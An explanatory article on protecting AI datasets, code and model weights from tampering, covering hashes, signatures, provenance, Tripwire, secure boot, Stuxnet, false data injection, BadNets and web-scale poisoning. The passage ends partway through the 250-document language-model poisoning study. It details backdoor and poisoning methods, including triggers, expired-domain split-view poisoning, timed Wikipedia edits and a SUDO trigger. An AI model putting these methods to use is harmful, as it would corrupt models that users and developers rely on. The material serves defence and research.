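# Protecting AI data and software from unauthorised changes

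## What can be changed in an AI system, and how a change is detected

An AI system consists of data, program code, a trained model and the machines that run them. Anyone who can alter one of these can alter what the system does, often without touching the rest. Data or software has integrity if nobody has changed it without authorisation. The main tools for checking integrity are cryptographic fingerprints and signatures, which engineers have extended from ordinary software security to datasets and models.

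Tampering is harder to spot in an AI model than in a program's source code. A reviewer can read source code and look for a line that does not belong, but a model is mostly a very long list of numbers, its weights, which training produces and which determine its behaviour. Google (2025), announcing a software library for signing models, described a model as an "uninspectable collection of weights". Because defenders can rarely find tampering by reading such a file, they usually have to settle for checking that it is the one its developer released.

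### The parts, and who can change them

A model learns its behaviour from training data. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with US, British and New Zealand agencies, says that an attacker who can manipulate the data can therefore manipulate the system's logic. Inserting or altering data for this purpose is called data poisoning. The people who collect and label training data can normally change it, as can the engineers who clean and store it. Many more people can change data taken from the web. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in a catalogue of attacks on machine learning that some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, so a person who buys one of the listed domains can replace the content there. Developers of language models also gather ratings and sample answers from large numbers of people, any of whom could submit bad ones.

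Once in operation, a system acts on machine data, meaning sensor readings, control signals, logs and other data that machines produce or act on. Device owners can change this data, and so can whoever runs the networks and databases it passes through. A language model may also read documents and web pages during a task, and their authors can edit them at any time. Unlike a stored file, a new reading has no earlier copy to compare it with. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends monitoring inputs for statistical change, and suggests that slow change probably reflects a changing world while abrupt change points to an attack. This rule is weak because an attacker can change data slowly, and innocent changes can be abrupt. One of the guidance's own examples of innocent change is an upstream system that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change the readings abruptly.

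An AI system also includes code, both the programs that train the model and those that run it for users. The developer's programmers can change this code, and so can the maintainers of every dependency, meaning other people's software that a program needs and usually downloads automatically. Dependencies come from registries, such as PyPI for Python packages or Hugging Face for models, and the registries' administrators also have access. The code an attacker changes need not be specific to AI. NIST gives a random number generator as an example of a component worth modifying.

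Several teams handle a model's weights. Google describes one team training a large general model, a second fine-tuning it (continuing the training on narrower data), and a third building it into an application. These teams often belong to different companies and pass the model along through a registry. Each team can legitimately change or replace the weights file while holding it, and an intruder at any of them can do the same without permission. The change may shift the model's behaviour slightly or add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger known to the attacker.

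The system prompt is a far easier target to change. It contains the operator's standing instructions, which a language model receives before each conversation. Other settings control such things as which version of the model answers and which tools it may use. The operator's staff can edit the prompt and these settings in seconds without a training run, but users normally cannot. However, as NIST points out, a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Text in a user's message or on a web page can therefore override the system prompt without altering the stored copy, so checking that copy would not reveal the override.

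To run a model, a machine copies the weights, code and prompt from storage into working memory, where the operating system and the machine's administrators can change them. In a rented data centre, some of those administrators may work for the cloud provider. A check on the stored file happens before this copying, so it misses any changes made in memory afterwards. NIST's list of what an attacker may control has no entry for memory, and NIST leaves attacks on the underlying platform to traditional cybersecurity. One partial solution is hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a statement about which software and settings it is running.

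### Integrity and secrecy

Integrity is different from secrecy, which means that only the right people can read something. Stealing a copy of a company's weights breaches secrecy but not integrity, since the company's own model runs as before. The weights of an openly published model are not secret, but everyone who downloads them has reason to check that their copy matches the original. Theft can still make later tampering easier, because an attacker who knows the weights and architecture can design stronger attacks.

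NIST uses "integrity" more broadly, counting as a violation any attack that forces a system to misperform in the way the attacker wants. Under this definition, putting markings on a stop sign so that a vision model classifies it as a speed limit sign is an integrity violation, even though the camera recorded the sign accurately and nobody altered a file. Hashes and signatures do not detect such attacks, because they only detect changes to the data or software itself.

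### Who makes the change

An outsider must first gain access. SLSA, an industry specification for securing and recording how software is built, lists several real cases. One attacker broke into the server holding the source code of the PHP programming language and inserted two malicious changes. Another used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage that users of Codecov, a code-testing service, downloaded from directly.

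A malicious insider already has the access needed to make an unauthorised change. For example, a contractor for SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, used ordinary repository rights to add a change that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor.

The compromised supplier is the hardest to guard against, because the victim installs the altered artefact willingly. An artefact is any file that makes up an AI system: a dataset, code package, model file, configuration or container image. An attack that reaches victims through a supplier's data, software or models is a supply-chain attack. In the event-stream case, an attacker who controlled an innocuous JavaScript dependency published a malicious version of it with no matching change in its public source code. Attackers can also offer a ready-trained model with a backdoor, and NIST cites research in which such backdoors survived both the customer's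 own fine-tuning and additional safety training.

These categories overlap. An outsider with a stolen password has the same access as the employee it belongs to, and a compromise at a supplier usually begins with an outsider or one of the supplier's own insiders. The categories are still worth separating because the defences differ. Better passwords help against outsiders. Requiring a second person to approve every change helps against a lone insider, and might have caught the SushiSwap contractor. Neither gives a customer control over what happens at a supplier.

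### Hashes

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, one of the algorithms in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), computes a 256-bit hash from any file of fewer than 2⁶⁴ bits (about 2.3 million terabytes), a limit high enough for even the largest models. The algorithm pads the file, splits it into 512-bit blocks and mixes each block in order into a running value, which becomes the hash after the last block. Since every block affects the hash, a change to any bit of the file will almost certainly produce a different one.

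"Almost" is needed because there are more possible files than possible hashes, so some different files must share a hash. The protection comes from how hard such files are to find. An attacker using brute force would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts, a number with 39 digits, to find any two files with the same hash. Constructing a file to match a hash that somebody else has already published is harder still.

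The calculation involves no secret, however. Anyone can hash a file, including the person who has just altered it.

### Keys and signatures

A digital signature adds a secret, the signer's private key, which nobody else may have. Anyone may have the mathematically related public key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer typically hashes the file, computes the signature from the hash and the private key, and supplies the signature with the file. The recipient hashes the file again and uses the public key to check the signature against the new hash.

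How can one key check what only the other can make? RSA, one of the techniques in the standard, works with remainders. The signer multiplies two secret prime numbers to get a number n, then chooses a public exponent e and a private exponent d that undo each other. With the toy primes 3 and 11, n is 33, and e = 3 and d = 7 will do. To sign a hash of 4, the signer computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. That is the signature. The recipient computes 16³ = 4,096, takes the remainder again, gets 4, and accepts. If somebody has altered the file so that its hash is now 5, the result no longer matches. (Real implementations also pad the hash before signing it.)

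Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out d, but nobody has a practical way to do the same on existing computers for an n of 2,048 bits, the minimum in the standard. Future quantum computers may be able to. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, in August 2024 the US government approved two signature standards designed to resist quantum computers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre already recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training datasets, and recommends that whoever makes each revision sign it.

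Verifying a signature shows which key was used, but not who owns that key. NIST gives the example of a person who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims that the President of the United States signed it. A recipient therefore needs evidence of who owns the key. This is commonly a certificate, which states the owner's name and public key and is signed by an organisation that the recipient already trusts. *Attestation internals*, part of the PyPI registry's documentation, describes the aim as being able to say that "Alice signed for foo", whereas older schemes could only name a key.

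Digital signatures also depend on the private key staying secret. Anyone who steals it can sign anything in the owner's name, and the signature will be valid.

### Release pipelines and provenance records

Software teams commonly use a release pipeline, an automated system that fetches the source code and dependencies, then builds, tests and signs the software and publishes it to a registry. This removes many opportunities for error and for covert tampering by individuals. It also concentrates trust in one system, so an attacker who controls the pipeline can alter every release and have it signed with the genuine key.

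A provenance record is a signed statement of which source, build system and steps produced an artefact. An earlier version of SLSA described it as recording where, when and how something was produced. The record is more credible when the build system generates and signs it, because a developer could otherwise falsify it. It is useful only to a recipient who knows what it should contain. When an attacker published a version of the browser extension The Great Suspender that did not come from its purported source code, a provenance record would have named the real source, but somebody would still have had to compare that with the purported one. For datasets, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends a signed log in which entries can be added but not removed, so that no single party can alter the data unnoticed.

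### A worked example

Suppose a bank downloads a language model from a registry. The model has three files: the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which governs how text is split into the units the model works with. A manifest comes with them, a list of the files with the hash of each. Before loading the model, the bank's software hashes the files it received and compares the results with the manifest. (The hashes below are invented, and shortened to eight digits.)

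| File | Hash in the manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| weights.bin | 7c1e90ab | e2045d3f | No |
| config.json | 3fa8d216 | 3fa8d216 | Yes |
| tokenizer.json | b95c0e74 | b95c0e74 | Yes |

An attacker has changed a single number in the weights file. The check fails, so the software does not load the model. The bank now knows which file differs, but not by how much or why. The check would also fail if the download were damaged, or if the publisher had uploaded a new version and forgotten to update the manifest.

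An attacker with write access to the registry can defeat this check. After changing the weights, the attacker hashes the new file and writes the new hash, e2045d3f, into the manifest. All three rows then match, and the bank loads the altered model. The software has confirmed only that the files agree with the manifest, which the attacker has changed. The basic defence that NIST describes for training data, where the provider publishes hashes and the downloader checks them, has the same weakness. It works only if the hashes reach the downloader by a route that the attacker cannot alter.

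Signing the manifest closes this gap, because an attacker who rewrites the manifest cannot produce a signature that matches it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation in which one signature covers the whole list of hashes. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the genuine weights of one release with the genuine configuration of another, and every signature would still be valid. Sigstore, a project that provides signing tools, has a library called *model_signing* that hashes each file or piece of a file, collects the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.

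The attacker can still delete the signature, which works if the bank does not require one, or sign the new manifest with a different key, which works if nobody checks whose key it is. The attacker can also put back an old release that was correctly signed at the time but has a known flaw. The bank therefore has to decide beforehand which signer and which version it will accept. The verification command that Maruseac and colleagues give for Sigstore signatures takes the expected signer's identity as an input.

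### Four questions about an artefact

Before using a model, a package or a dataset, a careful recipient would want to know four things:

1. Are these the same bytes?
2. Who vouched for them?
3. How were they made?
4. Are they harmless?

A hash shows only whether the bytes are the same as before, and only if the recipient has a trusted reference value to compare it with. A valid signature shows both that the bytes are unchanged and who vouched for them, provided that the recipient knows whose key it is and nobody has stolen it. It does not show how the signer obtained the file. Google proposes signing a model during training and verifying it at every later step, when somebody uploads it, deploys it or uses it as the starting point for more training. Google acknowledges that this protects users on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Signing also doesn't detect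 poisoned data, because a developer who unknowingly trains on it will sign the resulting model in good faith, and every later check on the signature will succeed.

A provenance record describes how an artefact was made. It can reveal that a package was built from the wrong source, but a package built correctly from malicious source will have a faultless record. SLSA explicitly excludes organisations that intentionally produce malicious software, and it does not assess whether programmers wrote the code securely.

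Establishing that an artefact is harmless requires inspecting and testing its content, and the methods for doing this are still weak for AI. NIST warns that finding poisoned examples in a large body of training data may be very difficult, and that ordinary vulnerability scanning will not find a backdoor in the weights, for which researchers are still developing detection methods. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises customers to ask suppliers for a formal certificate that their systems are free from *known* compromised data, and a supplier probably could not honestly certify more than that. NIST also suggests treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application so that a malicious output can do little damage.

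## Before 2017: altered programs and falsified sensor readings

### A backdoor that the source code does not show

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) described a way to tamper with a program that people could not detect by reading its source code. The attack worked through the compiler, the program that translates source code into the binary code that a processor runs. The paper is the printed version of the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system.

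The C compiler was written in C, so programmers used the existing compiler to compile each new version. Thompson began with a harmless consequence. To make the compiler accept "\v" as the vertical tab character, whose numeric code is 11, a programmer writes 11 into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The installed compiler now accepts "\v", so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with "\v". From then on the number appears only in the binary, and every compiler built with that binary inherits it.

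A backdoor can persist in the same way:

1. The attacker adds a rule to the compiler's source. When the compiler is given the Unix login program, it inserts code that makes login accept a password known to the attacker, as well as the user's own.
2. The attacker adds another rule. When the compiler is given its own source, it inserts both rules into the binary it produces.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the binary as the official compiler.
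4. The attacker deletes both rules from the source.

Anyone who now compiles the clean source gets a compiler that still contains both rules, and that compiler puts the backdoor into every login program it builds. A reviewer could read all the source code of both programs and find nothing wrong. An administrator who rebuilt everything from source after a suspected break-in would bring the backdoor back.

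Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have planted the bug in an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode instead, and that such bugs get harder to detect at each lower level. A source code review is therefore reliable only if the tools that turn the source into a running program are also trustworthy.

Thompson also seems to have tried the attack internally. He has confirmed this, according to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture. A mistake in the backdoor made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself, and someone in another department noticed the growth. Criminals later used simpler versions of the idea. In *Ken Thompson*, jpluimers (2016) points to a 2009 virus that targeted Delphi, a programming tool. The virus copied itself into a library that Delphi builds into every program,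 so developers distributed it with their own software.

Thompson's conclusion is a little too pessimistic, because a second compiler can reveal tampering in the first. David A. Wheeler worked out the method in a 2009 doctoral dissertation. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect binary has not been tampered with, and compiling the same source always gives the same output, the final binary should match the suspect one bit for bit. A hidden rule would make them differ. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to plant a compatible backdoor in the second compiler too. The test only checks the binary against the source, so someone still has to review the source.

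### Tripwire

Most intruders simply broke into a machine and replaced some of its programs, and the administrator then had to work out which ones. In *Monitoring File System Integrity with Tripwire*, Kim and Spafford tell the story of Ellen, who runs 50 Unix computers and finds that somebody logged in with full privileges at 3 am. The intruder has deleted the audit files on each machine, so she cannot use the logs to find out what changed.

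File dates and simple checksums were not much help either. In attacks at the time, intruders altered shared libraries, reset the modification dates and adjusted the contents until the files matched their old CRC checksums. A CRC is a short value designed to catch accidental errors, and an attacker can easily choose a few extra bytes to produce any CRC. The cryptographic hashes described in the previous section are designed to prevent this.

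Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford of Purdue University released a program called Tripwire on 2 November 1992, and by early 1994, as they reported in Kim and Spafford (1994), in *Experiences with Tripwire*, thousands of sites were using it. As an algorithm it is short:

1. **Baseline.** On a system that the administrator believes to be clean, Tripwire goes through a chosen list of files. For each one it records attributes such as size, owner and permissions, and computes several hashes using algorithms from different families, in case one of them turns out to be weak.
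2. **Protected database.** The administrator stores these records where an intruder cannot rewrite them, ideally on a disk that is physically read-only.
3. **Recomputation.** At intervals, Tripwire goes through the files again and computes the same values.
4. **Comparison.** Tripwire lists every file that somebody has added, deleted or changed. The administrator then decides which changes were legitimate and updates the baseline for those.

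Each step can fail. If the machine was already compromised when the administrator took the baseline, Tripwire records the attacker's version as the correct one, and a compiler like Thompson's would pass every later check. Softpanorama, a site for Unix administrators, notes that viruses have successfully attacked integrity checkers' databases and programs, and therefore prefers read-only media to encryption. An intruder who controls the operating system can also show Tripwire the original contents of a file while running the altered one, so a thorough check requires starting the computer from a separate clean disk.

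The comparison step is probably the most tedious, because a routine software update can change hundreds of files and somebody has to separate those changes from an intruder's. The method therefore suits files that should rarely change, such as a model's weights, but not a folder of training data that grows every day.

### Code signing and secure boot

Tripwire finds an altered program after it has been installed, and perhaps after it has run. With code signing, the publisher signs the program, and the operating system verifies the signature before installing or running it. The user needs no baseline, because the publisher supplies the reference value. Microsoft introduced a signing scheme for Windows programs in 1996, and 64-bit versions of Windows later began to block unsigned drivers, which are programs that run with the operating system's privileges.

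An attacker who can alter the operating system can simply switch this check off. Secure boot addresses the problem by starting the checks before the operating system loads:

1. The computer starts running firmware, which is software stored in a chip on the main board. The firmware holds one or more public keys.
2. The firmware checks the signature on the bootloader, a small program that loads the operating system, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
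3. The bootloader checks the operating system's kernel, or core, in the same way.
4. The kernel checks each driver before loading it.

If an attacker alters the kernel, the bootloader will not start it. If the attacker also alters the bootloader, the firmware will not start that. But no earlier stage checks the firmware, so the manufacturer has to protect it physically, for example by putting the first instructions and a hash of the key in memory that nobody can rewrite. PC makers widely adopted a standard version of secure boot from 2012.

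The chain proves that each stage had an acceptable signature when it was loaded. An old bootloader with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the firmware also needs an up-to-date list of versions to reject. The chain also doesn't help if the signer was deceived. In 2015, Chinese developers downloaded altered copies of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, which inserted malicious code into the apps they built. The developers signed those apps with their own keys, and Apple accepted them into its App Store.

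### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It made several changes at once, each of which defeated a check that the plant's engineers might have relied on.

The Stuxnet worm installed drivers on Windows computers. The drivers had valid signatures, made with keys apparently stolen from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware companies, so Windows treated them as ordinary hardware software from known manufacturers. The issuer revoked the certificates after the worm was discovered, but by then it had been spreading for at least a year.

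Stuxnet's main target was the code in the plant's programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that read sensors and operate valves and motors. Engineers wrote programs for these Siemens controllers on a Windows computer and transferred them using a library file. Stuxnet replaced that file with one that added malicious code to the controllers and hid this code when an engineer read a controller's program back to inspect it. This is close to Thompson's attack, since the attacker had altered the tool used to inspect the program. A Tripwire check of the Windows computer, run from a clean disk, should have revealed the replaced library.

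Stuxnet also falsified sensor data. According to Ralph Langner, a German industrial control specialist who analysed the worm, one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it manipulated the valves. Operators and automatic protection systems therefore received readings that showed normal operation. Plausibility checks would not have exposed the replay because the readings were genuine but old.

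### False data that fits together

Replaying old readings works best when the plant is supposed to be steady. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed how an attacker can instead invent new readings that pass a standard check.

A grid operator cannot measure everything directly, and meters are sometimes wrong. Software therefore combines many meter readings into an estimate of the grid's state, and control-room staff use the estimate to look for trouble and decide what to do about it. In the simplified linear model, the relation is

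z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of readings, x is the list of unknown quantities that describe the state, and e is measurement error. H is a table of numbers, derived from the layout of the grid, that converts a state into the readings it should produce. The software picks the estimate x̂ that minimises the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings and the predicted readings, Hx̂. These differences, z − Hx̂, are called the residual. If the residual is large, at least one meter is probably wrong, and the software raises an alarm.

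Suppose the attacker adds a list of errors a to the readings, and chooses a = Hc for some list of numbers c. These are exactly the changes that the meters would show if the true state had shifted by c. The least-squares estimate therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is the old residual. Whatever c the attacker picks, the alarm is no more likely to sound than before.

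An example with two sensors that measure the same quantity shows this. H then consists of two ones, and the least-squares estimate is the average of the readings. Both sensors correctly read 10, and the software raises an alarm if any residual exceeds 1.

| Change by the attacker | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 and 10 | 10 | 0 and 0 | No |
| Adds 5 to one sensor | 15 and 10 | 12.5 | 2.5 and −2.5 | Yes |
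| Adds 5 to both sensors | 15 and 15 | 15 | 0 and 0 | No |

In the last row, the estimate is wrong by 5, and the residuals are as small as they were before the attack. The check tests whether the readings agree with each other, and an attacker who controls enough sensors can make false readings agree.

With m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls k meters has to find a non-zero c for which Hc is zero at the other m − k meters. This gives m − k equations in n unknowns, which always have a non-zero solution if k is at least m − n + 1. With two meters and one unknown, the attacker needs both meters. With 100 meters and 60 unknowns, any 41 meters are enough, and a few well-chosen ones may be enough because each meter's reading depends on only a few of the unknowns.

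The attacker must know H, and therefore how the grid is connected. Real grids also follow nonlinear equations, so errors computed from the linear model fit only approximately and may be detectable if they are large. Liu and colleagues tested their attacks only in simulations of standard test grids. Still, the result applies well beyond power grids. A trained model that looks for anomalies by comparing sensors with one another would miss false readings that are all consistent with the same false state.

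### Protecting the readings

Defenders can authenticate sensor messages using a secret key shared by the sensor and the receiver. The sensor sends each reading with a counter and a short code computed from the reading, the counter and the key. An attacker without the key cannot compute the right code for an altered reading, and the receiver can use the counter to detect replayed messages. In the two-sensor example, the receiver would detect an attacker on the network adding 5 to a reading. But authentication only detects changes made between the sensor and the receiver. If the attacker holds a flame under a thermometer, or has taken over the sensor itself, the false reading arrives with a valid code. Stuxnet falsified readings inside the controller, after they had arrived. Many older industrial protocols have no authentication, and replacing the equipment that uses them is slow and expensive.

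Another defence is an independent measurement that the attacker cannot reach. If one of the two sensors is on a separate, well-guarded line, the attacker can alter only the other, and the residual reveals the attack. For a whole grid, the operator needs to protect enough meters that their readings alone determine the state. Any a = Hc that leaves all of those meters unchanged must then have c equal to zero, so the attacker cannot shift the estimate without raising the residual. The meters must also be independent in practice, because an attacker who compromises a computer can falsify the readings of every sensor that reports through it.

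In 2009, a year before the discovery of Stuxnet, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a third approach, designed to detect replayed readings. The control system adds a small random signal to its commands, so a pump that should run at a setting of 100 might get 101, then 98, then 100.5. Genuine flow readings follow these changes after a short delay, whereas a recording follows the random changes from the day it was made. Sensor noise hides the effect in any single reading, so the software looks for the pattern over many. The signal makes control slightly worse, because the pump is never quite at its best setting. It must also stay secret, because an attacker who can see the commands and has a good model of the plant can calculate the expected response and fake it. Malware inside the controller, as at Natanz, would have access to those commands.

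### Official guidance on AI in industrial control

Industrial operators now feed the same kinds of sensor data to trained models. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with two other US agencies and six from other countries. In its examples, some controllers run small models that detect anomalies or balance loads, and other models use plant records to predict when equipment will need maintenance. The principles are voluntary, unlike the EU's Machinery Regulation.

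CISA asks operators to control who can view or modify the data that trains a model, to log the inputs and outputs of every AI component, and to keep a record of a known good state they can return to. Staff should learn to check a model's output against alternative sensors, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or against their own senses. This independent-measurement defence makes it difficult to deceive staff over a network, because a worker can hear, for example, that a machine is running too fast.

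The guidance also recommends a human in the loop where AI can control equipment, because problems may escalate before operators notice them. Human oversight depends heavily on those alternative sensors, and would have done little against Stuxnet because the operators were watching false readings. If the model fails, the plant should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", mainly because they can invent plausible but false information.

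Another recommendation is to push data from the plant's network to the AI system, preferably through a one-way link, without giving that system lasting access to the network. This stops an intruder in the AI system from reaching the controllers, but falsified readings can still reach the model.

Attacks on controllers have become more common. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory with six other US bodies, describes attacks on water, energy and government facilities. At one facility, the attackers loaded an altered program that kept the normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The FBI also found altered data on operators' displays, and changes that disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could become unsafe without warning. The attackers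 reached badly configured controllers over the internet using the manufacturers' own programming software, and did not need stolen signing keys. One recommended defence for Rockwell controllers is turning a physical switch on the device to its "run" position.

The NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) followed in August. Attackers were using AI to write scripts that looked like monitoring tools but could read and write a controller's memory. The targeted models include the S7-300 and S7-400, the families that Stuxnet altered. The NSA asks owners to compare firmware versions with a trusted "gold copy", check the control programs for changes, and look for configuration changes that have no matching work order. This is largely Tripwire's procedure, and like Tripwire it can fail if the computer that reads the controller is compromised.

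US agencies are also promoting "zero trust", in which a network's owner assumes that an intruder may already be inside. In April, CISA (2026) published a guide to applying it in industrial systems. The NSA has since issued its own guide, which ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* says calls for continuous verification of users, devices and communications. Many plants are far from meeting that standard. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, where many of the affected devices had default passwords or none and should never have been connected to the internet. An industry coalition has asked CISA to issue binding rules, though these would cover only equipment owned by federal agencies.

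## From 2017: models altered through their training data

Stuxnet fed false readings to a plant that was already running, but an attacker can also alter data while a model is still learning from it. The effect then stays in the model's weights. Researchers began to study this closely around 2017, when many companies were already using models and datasets made by others.

### BadNets

Buyers usually test a trained model's accuracy on labelled examples withheld from the trainer, and accept the model if it gets enough of them right. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a model can pass this test and still contain a backdoor.

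The attacker in their main scenario is a company that trains models for others. Training an image model could take weeks on many graphics processors, so customers often outsourced it. The customer specifies the network's design and the trainer returns only the weights. The attacker therefore cannot add a second network that watches for the trigger, and has to find weights that make the ordinary network do both jobs:

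1. The attacker copies some of the training images and adds a trigger to each copy, such as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner.
2. The attacker labels the copies with the answer that the trigger should produce.
3. The attacker adds the copies to the training set and trains the network, adjusting the training settings if necessary.

Gu and colleagues tested backdoors on a network that reads handwritten digits with 99.5% accuracy. They made a backdoored version for each of the 90 ways to misread one digit as another. On clean images, the error rate rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and sometimes fell slightly. On images with an added bright pixel, the networks gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91% of the time. A buyer who tests a network only on clean images therefore cannot detect the backdoor.

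The researchers also trained detectors on 8,612 images of US road signs. The triggers were images of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The backdoored detectors misclassified 90% to 94% of stop signs bearing a trigger as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

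Many users retrain a downloaded model for their own task, which might remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the last three layers of a backdoored US sign detector on clean images of Swedish signs, leaving the earlier layers unchanged.

| Origin of the Swedish detector | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US detector | 72.7% | 70.2% |
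| Backdoored US detector | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US detector, trigger response amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |

A backdoor meant to cause random errors had originally cut accuracy on triggered images of US signs to 1.3%. Retraining weakened the backdoor considerably but did not remove it. The attacker could strengthen it before retraining by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger-detecting neurons, but this also made the sign detector less accurate on clean images, which might have made a careful buyer suspicious.

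Gu and colleagues also looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then a popular list of ready-trained models. Its download script checked hashes correctly, but people who downloaded a file by hand could skip the check. For one well-known model, the published hash did not match the file, probably because the author had forgotten to update it. None of the 24 comments under the model mentioned the mismatch. Another 22 entries had no hash. The researchers recommended digital signatures for models, although these would not expose a malicious trainer. Developers adopted signatures only years later.

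### Poisoning a dataset from outside

The BadNets attacker controls the whole training process. Most outsiders don't have that control, and research on poisoning had largely skipped how they would get altered examples into someone else's dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to do it in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*.

One attack, called split-view poisoning, exploits datasets published as lists of web addresses, where anyone who buys a listed domain can replace the content. Large image datasets often take this form, with a caption for each address, because the images might take up hundreds of terabytes and publishing copies raises copyright and privacy problems. Users may download the images years after the maintainer compiled the list, and by then some of the domain names have expired.

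"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated that an attacker could spend $60 a year on expired domains and control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used datasets. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. COYO-700M was vulnerable even on the day it was released. Its list of images had taken nearly a year to compile, and by then 0.1% of them were on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

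The attacker can change the images but not the captions, which are in the published list. To test whether this was enough, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing images whose captions already suited the attack. They then trained an image model on this copy. The model gave a chosen picture the wrong label they wanted in 60% of cases. Another version of the attack, meant to make a filter treat a harmless picture as not safe for work, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

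People were still downloading these datasets. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset they monitored, returned an error message to every visitor, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out the attack on the two datasets they examined. The one domain that looked suspicious belonged to a speculator whose server returned an advertisement for every image request.

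A maintainer can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each image next to its address. The downloader hashes what it receives and discards anything that does not match. The maintainers of six datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted them, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check the hashes.

A hash check also rejects harmless changes. If a website resizes, crops or recompresses a photograph, people see the same picture, but the hash no longer matches. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. Five years later, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Someone applying the check strictly would have discarded 62% of the available images. "Perceptual" hashes stay the same when an image changes slightly, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to match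 one.

The other attack targets datasets made from regular snapshots of a site that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time would rarely end up in a training set. But Wikipedia copied its English articles for public download on the 1st and 20th of each month, in a fixed order and at a steady pace. If the last run reached an article 7 hours and 40 minutes after it started, the next will take about as long to reach it, so the attacker edits the article shortly before then. Volunteers may revert the edit, but it stays in the snapshot.

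The predictions were usually right to within about half an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way. For the other language editions they studied, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. These estimates don't account for Wikipedia's limits on how fast one person can edit or its ability to block accounts, so no real attacker would get close to them.

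Hashes don't help here because the altered text is in the official copy. Wikipedia could instead copy articles in random order when it makes a snapshot, so an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for the whole run. If the run took 24 hours and volunteers needed 2.5 hours to notice vandalism, about 90% of articles would be safe from a single badly timed edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Both methods depend on a person noticing the altered text.

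### The 250-document study

Earlier studies of backdoors in large language models assumed that the attacker controlled a percentage of the training data, typically 0.1%. On this assumption, larger models are harder to attack because they train on more data, so the attacker has to plant more text. A model with 13 billion weights would normally train on about 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments). If documents average 1,680 tokens, the attacker would have to plant about 155,000 documents to control 0.1% of the data.

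Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. The amount of clean data grew in proportion to the model's size, and for the two smaller sizes the researchers also tried half and double the normal amount.

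According to Anthropic's account of the work, the team made each poisoned document by taking up to 1,000 characters from the start of an ordinary text, adding the word SUDO in angle brackets as the trigger, and following it with 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns the pattern should write normally until the trigger appears, and then produce gibberish.

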